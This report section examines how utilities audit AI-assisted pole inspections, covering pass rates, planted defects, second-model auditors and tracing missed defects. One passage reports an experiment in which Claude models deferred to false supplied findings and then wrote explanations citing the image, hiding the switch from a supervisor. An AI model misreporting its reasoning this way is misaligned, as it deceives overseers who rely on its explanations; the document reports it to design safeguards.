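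PG&E's existing quality checks would not serve the same purpose, because the sampling plan in *Submission of PG&E's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan Draft Decision Non-Substantive Errata* (Leyno, 2025) prioritizes high-risk poles and does not separate flagged structures from unflagged ones.

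## Checking the whole process with planted defects, second readers and field visits

A sample of unflagged images shows what the model missed, but a defect can also go unphotographed, be overlooked by the inspector or be rated too low. The usual check is for a second person to review the same photographs. PG&E does this for most of its inspections, and its results show that a high score on such a check can prove little.

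### PG&E's two layers of review

In October 2025, Filsinger Energy Partners reported that PG&E's quality control group re-reviews about 80% of inspections and that a separate quality assurance group checks about 2,000 a year. The quality control share may be nearer 70%. According to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026), quality control reviewed about 198,000 of the more than 279,000 inspections in 2025.

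A quality control reviewer works at a desk and completes a separate checklist for each structure. The reviewer sends any finding to an expert and reports the most urgent ones directly to a supervisor. If photographs are missing, the reviewer can ask for a new inspection. Quality assurance inspectors, who are qualified electrical workers, then check both the original inspection and the quality control review. They work partly at desks and partly in the field, where they mostly inspect from the ground.

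An inspection passes if the reviewer finds no error involving the three most urgent classes of tag (A, X and B). The target pass rate for quality control was 95%. By the end of July 2025 the actual rates were 99.99% and 99.90%, and the full-year figures were similar.

| Check in 2025 | Inspections checked | Pass rate | Failures this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control, distribution | 177,742 | 99.92% | About 140 |
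| Quality control, transmission | 19,842 | 99.99% | About 2 |
| Quality assurance, distribution | 1,781 | 99.83% | 3 |
| Quality assurance, transmission | 1,783 | 100% | 0 |

Filsinger Energy Partners, the monitor, gives July figures of 99.99% for distribution and 99.90% for transmission. These are almost the reverse of the full-year figures, so the monitor may have swapped them. It also reports that quality control had found only two errors on transmission structures by July. Two errors would give 99.90% only if quality control had reviewed about 2,000 structures, but it was on schedule to review 17,450 in the year.

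### What a pass rate of 99.9% can show

A pass rate has the same weakness as accuracy, because it counts all the sound structures the inspector correctly left alone. If an inspector at the example utility reported no defects, a reviewer could find fault with at most 300 of the 10,000 inspections, so the pass rate would be at least 97%, comfortably above PG&E's target.

The share of urgent defects that the first inspection found would be a more useful measure. PG&E doesn't publish it, but a rough estimate is possible. In 2025, urgent tags amounted to about 2.3% of its aerial inspections in high-fire-threat areas. At that rate, the first inspectors would have found about 4,100 urgent conditions on the distribution structures that quality control reviewed, and missed about 140 that the reviewers then found. They would have found about 97% of the urgent conditions known to either group, which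 is a good result. The miss rate of about 3% is much higher than the 0.08% failure rate because the failure rate is a share of all the structures reviewed, most of which had no urgent condition.

Neither figure includes defects that both the inspector and the reviewer missed, so worse photographs would make the inspectors seem more accurate. The example's inspector misses 60 defects. If reviewers re-examine 80% of the structures and find 80% of the missed defects there, they find 38, the pass rate is 99.5%, and 22 defects remain. But if 40 of the 60 don't show in any photograph, the reviewers find only 13, the pass rate rises to 99.8%, and 47 defects remain.

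Two desktop reviewers of the same images can both miss a crack on the far side of an insulator, decay inside a pole, or a loose bolt in a blurred picture. They also tend to follow the same instructions, so both may miss a hazard that the instructions leave out. How often reviewers expect to find an error also affects whether they notice one. Quality control found an error that counted in about one distribution inspection in 1,250, so its reviewers are looking for something far rarer than the rare targets in the laboratory experiments.

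PG&E may already have the data to estimate these shared misses. Its reviewers fill in their own checklists, so it could count how many of the inspectors' urgent findings the reviewers also recorded. As with any comparison of two readers, the estimate would be a lower limit.

PG&E plans to do much less re-review from 2026. Under the sampling plan that Leyno submitted in December 2025, quality control will check 65,000 of 350,000 distribution poles and 9,458 of 22,000 transmission structures, about 20% of the total. Quality assurance will check 384 poles and 378 structures. These are targets, and PG&E exceeded its targets in 2025. Because both groups give priority to high-risk structures, the pass rate does not describe the average inspection.

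The quality assurance samples are big enough to estimate a pass rate to within 5 percentage points. That is too coarse for urgent defects, which fewer than 5% of structures have. Among 384 of the example utility's structures, about 12 would have a serious defect, and the inspector would have missed two or three of them. An inspector who reported no defects at all would fail on about 12 structures, a pass rate of about 97%, and would usually meet the 95% target for 2026. The target rises to 97% in 2028, and the same inspector would then meet it about half the time.

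The cut in quality control may do little harm if PG&E spends the savings on other kinds of checks. At 40 reviews a day, the quality control group needed about 31 person-days to find each error that counted on distribution structures.

### Looking again by a different method

A second look reveals more when it uses different pictures, a different viewpoint or no pictures at all. PG&E's 2025 pilot inspection of the wires between transmission towers still used desktop review, but its drones took new photographs close enough to show individual strands.

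Filsinger Energy Partners reports that seven of the 85 new tags that resulted were in the top class, A, and the other 78 were in the less urgent classes E and F. Even after the regular inspections, PG&E also did not know about more than 60% of the splices on these spans, which are joints that can fail.

The pilot found a top-priority condition on about one span in 220, while quality control found an error that counted in about one transmission inspection in 10,000. The comparison is rough and doesn't show that inspectors were careless, since some damage may have developed after the last regular inspection and regular drone flights concentrate on the towers. But re-reviewing the regular pictures could not have revealed damage they did not show.

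In another programme in 2025, PG&E sent drones along nine distribution circuits with many unexplained outages and found 86 urgent conditions, including 5 A tags and 13 X tags. PG&E chose these circuits because of their outages, so the result can't be extended to the rest of its network. It does show that a utility can use outage records to choose where to inspect again for defects the first inspection may have missed.

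Electrical sensors don't depend on photographs. PG&E estimates that its sensors and smart meters helped prevent 17 fires in 2025 by detecting hazards on the lines. It also studied whether two types of sensor could supplement field inspections and concluded that the technology needs further work first. A utility could still check each fault a sensor detects against the last photographs of that equipment.

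Many simpler checks cost little compared with a drone inspection. The prices below are SDG&E's averages per pole for 2019 to 2023, from Kaminsky.

| Check | What it can add | Cost per pole |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Obvious damage since the last flight | $3 |
| Infrared inspection | Heat from a failing connection | $17 |
| Detailed ground inspection | The view from below and the pole's surroundings | $18 |
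| Intrusive inspection | Decay inside a wooden pole | $69 |
| Drone inspection | The pole top at close range | $662 |

An infrared check and a detailed ground inspection of 300 randomly chosen poles would cost about $10,500 at these prices. The real cost would be higher because inspectors would have to travel between scattered poles instead of working along a line.

Field visits can reveal missed defects only if they include structures without tags. By July 2025, Filsinger Energy Partners had visited the sites of 102 open B tags and referred three for another look, and PG&E has since completed all three repairs. These visits test whether known problems are getting worse or waiting too long for repair, but they don't measure how many problems were never recorded.

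### Comparing drone and ground inspections

SDG&E's comparison of drone and detailed ground inspections is much larger than any of these checks, but the two kinds of inspection covered different poles. According to Kaminsky, drone inspections found fire or safety issues on 11% to 28% of poles in each year from 2019 to 2023, while ground inspections found them on 2.5% to 3.3%.

From 2019 to 2022, drones covered the most fire-prone zone first, then the next zone and some canyon areas near homes, while ground inspectors followed their five-year cycle. In 2023, SDG&E sent the drones to the poles it ranked as riskiest, a ranking based partly on how likely the poles were to have damage. A higher rate of findings was therefore to be expected that year, even if drones were no better than ground inspectors at detecting damage.

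The 2022 study attached to Kaminsky's testimony found a smaller gap, with drone inspections about twice as likely to lead to wildfire-related findings. A statistical test showed that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference, but it can't distinguish better detection from differences in the poles. The study explicitly does not attribute the gap to any cause.

Drones probably find more defects than ground inspectors do, since they have photographed hollow pole tops and split crossarms that looked sound from below. To measure how many more, SDG&E could have a ground inspector visit 300 randomly chosen poles that its drones are about to photograph, with neither team seeing the other's findings. Both teams should finish before crews make any non-emergency repairs. At the 2023 price of $32 per ground inspection, this would cost about $10,000, plus any extra travel.

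SDG&E has instead begun to combine the two programmes. Since 2023 its drone inspections have also met the requirements for detailed ground inspections, and it cancelled about 2,000 ground inspections that year. This avoids duplicate work but also removes an independent check on those poles. Keeping both inspections on a small random sample would preserve the check at little cost.

The comparison also led SDG&E to set up a dedicated ground inspection team whose members had not necessarily built or repaired the equipment they inspect, partly to make their judgement more independent. Utilities should apply the same principle to second readers, since people who check their own work have a reason to pass it.

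### Planting known defects in the queue

None of these checks measures how often a reviewer misses a defect that is clearly visible in the image. To measure that, the utility needs images with known answers. Airport security has long used a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener reports the threat or passes the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial and records the result.

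A utility could do the same with old photographs of real damage. It would take the full set of pictures of a defective pole, run the current model on them, and put the pole in the ordinary review queue. The reviewer would see any flags the model produced, without knowing the case was a test.

If the example utility planted one known defect for every 20 flagged structures, it would add 62 cases and about a day and a half of work. Suppose the reviewers found 56 of the 62, or 90%. Their true detection rate for similar defects could be from about 80% to 96%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the team, but the sample is too small to compare individuals. With five reviewers, each would see about 12 planted defects, and someone who found 11 could have a true detection rate as low as 62%.

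Planted defects can also be used to estimate the share of defects that auditors find, which is needed to correct the results of the audit of unflagged images. If auditors find 42 of 60 planted defects, their detection rate is about 70%. If they also find seven real defects in a sample of 3,000 unflagged structures, the corrected estimate is 8,760 × 7 ÷ (3,000 × 0.7), or about 29 missed defects. The planted defects should be ones that an earlier model missed, because defects that are easy for a model to detect may be easy for auditors too.

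Planting defects is easier to justify as a way to measure what share of defects reviewers catch than as a way to make them better at finding real ones, because the evidence for that improvement is mixed and comes from other fields. But if planting does keep reviewers alert, they will catch a larger share with planted defects in the queue than without them, so a utility that stops planting shouldn't assume that the measured rate still holds.

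The main difficulty with planted defects is making them realistic. A crack pasted into a clean picture may have the wrong lighting or sharpness, and reviewers can learn to spot the editing instead of the damage. Whole sets of real photographs avoid this, but an old date, an unfamiliar landscape or a pole number from another district can reveal that the case is a test. The software should hide or replace such details, and no reviewer should see the same case twice.

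The test can also be too easy if all its defects come from a library of past findings, which contains only damage that someone noticed. It should include defects that one inspector missed and that another person, a repair crew or an equipment failure later revealed, as long as they are visible in the original pictures. PG&E's roughly 140 failed distribution inspections in 2025 would be a good source. The test also needs some structures known to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who confirmed every flag would get a perfect score.

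A planted image tests only the review. To test the flight and the camera too, a utility could mount damaged parts on a disconnected pole at a training yard, add the pole to a pilot's list, and follow the defect from the photograph to the draft repair order. Pilots would soon recognise the yard, so this can't be a routine measure of performance. But it could reveal that a flight plan never captures the back of an insulator.

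The worst outcome would be a planted defect that sends a crew to a sound pole, or one that replaces a real pole's pictures so that nobody reviews them. A few precautions reduce these risks:

- Each planted case has a hidden label, and the work-order system rejects any finding with that label.
- Planted cases have their own record numbers and are added to the queue without displacing a real structure.
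- The software reveals the test as soon as the reviewer submits a finding, before anyone calls a supervisor or posts it in a group chat.
- Someone checks each day that every planted case has left the queue, and excludes them from inspection counts and training data.

Reviewers must also treat every emergency as real until the software tells them otherwise. If they start to guess which ones are tests, they could be slow to act on a real one, such as a live wire hanging from a broken insulator. It may therefore be better to plant few Level 1 defects in the live queue and to test reviewers on such defects in separate training sessions.

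### Using a second AI model as an auditor

A second model could examine the 8,760 structures the first one didn't flag. If it also flagged 90% of defective structures and 10% of sound ones, and its misses were independent of the first model's, it would flag 27 of the 30 missed defects and 873 sound structures. People would need about 22 person-days to review these flags, compared with 219 to review all 8,760 structures. If they confirmed the usual 90% of flagged defects, they would find about 24.

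The two models are unlikely to be independent, however, because both are given the same pictures and may have been trained on the same inspectors' labels. If the second model flagged only six of the 30, people would do almost as much work to find about five defects. Agreement on nearly every structure provides little reassurance, since the models would still agree that often if both missed every defect of one type.

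A utility can test whether two models make the same errors by using defects that were in neither model's training data, preferably ones that field visits or repair crews found. Suppose each model misses 10 of 100 such defects. If their errors were independent, they would have about one miss in common. If they have seven in common, the second model catches only three of the first model's ten misses. A model trained on another utility's pictures might share fewer errors, though it may be worse at recognizing defects in the local equipment.

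Two models can also raise the same false alarms. Running a second model over the 997 flags that reviewers dismissed might reveal some of the 27 wrong dismissals. But the first model wrongly flagged the other 970 structures, and the second may well flag more than 10% of them too. If it flagged half of them, people would have to recheck about 500 structures, which is not much better than rechecking all 997.

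Another risk is that a general-purpose AI model that can read instructions may defer to a finding it is given, as the Claude models did in the 2026 medical-imaging experiment by Roy and colleagues. The models deferred most often to a false finding attributed to a radiologist. But that finding also came in a different form from an analysis tool's output, so the experiment can't show whether the radiologist's authority made the difference.

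When a model switched to a wrong answer, its explanation almost never mentioned any conflict with the supplied finding, and most explanations cited the image as the basis for the new answer. In one case, the highest-tier model first described a normally curved diaphragm, then reported that the normal curve was missing after it received the false finding. A supervisor who read only the final explanation would have thought that the model had checked the image and independently agreed with the finding.

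When instructed to verify findings against the image, the lowest-tier model abandoned 50% of its correct answers after a false tool finding, compared with 83% without the instruction. The instruction seemed to help, but the sample was too small to be sure. The highest-tier model rarely changed its answer because of the tool, but it may have largely ignored the tool rather than judged its findings well. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. Ignoring the tool would be acceptable in an auditor meant to work independently, but not in one meant to weigh the first model's evidence.

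The percentages may not apply to photographs of poles, but the precaution takes little effort. The second model should record its answer before it receives the inspector's findings or the first model's flags. Ordinary software can then compare the answers and send disagreements to a person. The utility should store that first answer and not rely on the model's later explanation of it.

Even a good AI auditor can't replace a random sample reviewed by people, because its flags don't show how many defects were missed by both the auditor and the model it checks. The auditor can be tested with planted defects, just as human reviewers are, as long as the planted images were not in its training data.

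### Tracing a miss

When a crew, a patrol or a failure reveals a defect that the inspection missed, the utility should find out which step caused the miss. This requires records from the time of the inspection, because a model retrained since then may score the old pictures differently.

For each structure, the log should contain the pictures, the model version, the parts the model recognised, every score (including those below the threshold), and the threshold. It should record who reviewed the structure, which pictures they opened, their first and final judgements, and the edition of the inspection instructions. It should also include any later changes to a tag's priority and the name of whoever made them.

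| What the records show | Where the process failed | What to search next |
|---|---|---|
| No picture shows the damaged part | Flight plan or camera | Structures photographed from the same angles |
| The model did not recognise the part | Component detection | Structures with fewer recognised parts than the records list |
| The crack scored 0.42 with a threshold of 0.5 | Threshold | Stored scores just below 0.5 for the same defect type |
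| A reviewer dismissed the flag | Human review | Other dismissed flags of that type, and a sample of that reviewer's work |
| A tag existed but had the wrong priority or no owner | Severity rating or follow-up | Open and cancelled tags for the same condition |
| The part looks sound in clear old pictures | Possibly none, if the damage is new | Similar equipment with long gaps between inspections |

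A missed crack can look careless in hindsight, because someone who knows where it is will see it easily in the old picture. A fairer test is to mix that picture with pictures of ordinary structures and show them to ten inspectors who don't know the outcome. If nine find the crack, the original reviewer probably made a mistake. If only one does, retraining that reviewer won't solve the problem, and the utility needs better pictures or clearer instructions.

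A check of the whole process can start with failures that happen soon after an inspection. The SDG&E study examined 60 outages in fire-prone areas that it attributed to equipment problems an inspection might have caught. Of these, 45 were on poles whose last inspection was a detailed ground inspection, and 13 of the 45 happened within a year of it. If the 45 outages had been spread evenly over the five-year inspection cycle, about nine would have happened in the first year. The excess could be chance, but if the inspections were effective, there should have been fewer than nine.

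Three small fires also started within a year of a ground inspection, one from a failed wire and two from failed connectors. The study suggests that some faults inside equipment may be impossible to see, so an early failure does not always mean that an inspector missed something. Some of the study's inspection dates are estimates.

Before the September 2023 fire at a steel pole, for example, inspectors had missed that a metal fence was touching the pole. After the fire, PG&E's failure analysts looked for the same condition elsewhere and identified 43 open tags for metal touching steel structures.

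Filsinger Energy Partners reported that the problem went beyond the inspectors. PG&E assigned some tags to the department that negotiates with landowners, but didn't consistently tell it about them. PG&E now notifies the department automatically and assigns an agent within 24 hours. An agent must return to the site before closing a tag. PG&E completed the last of three sets of corrective actions in 2025, about two years after the fire.

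The monitor's reports don't name AI as a cause of the missed contact, the errors in PG&E's quality checks or the damage found in the span pilot. But the fire illustrates a limit that would also apply to a search after an AI miss. The 43 tags covered contacts that someone had already recorded, so a search of tags alone can't find another fence that inspectors overlooked, as they did at the pole where the fire started. To find one, PG&E would have to search its stored photographs of steel structures or send people to look. It already uses its Waldo model to search old photographs for risky connectors, so a similar search for fences may be feasible, with people checking a random sample of the structures the model doesn't flag.
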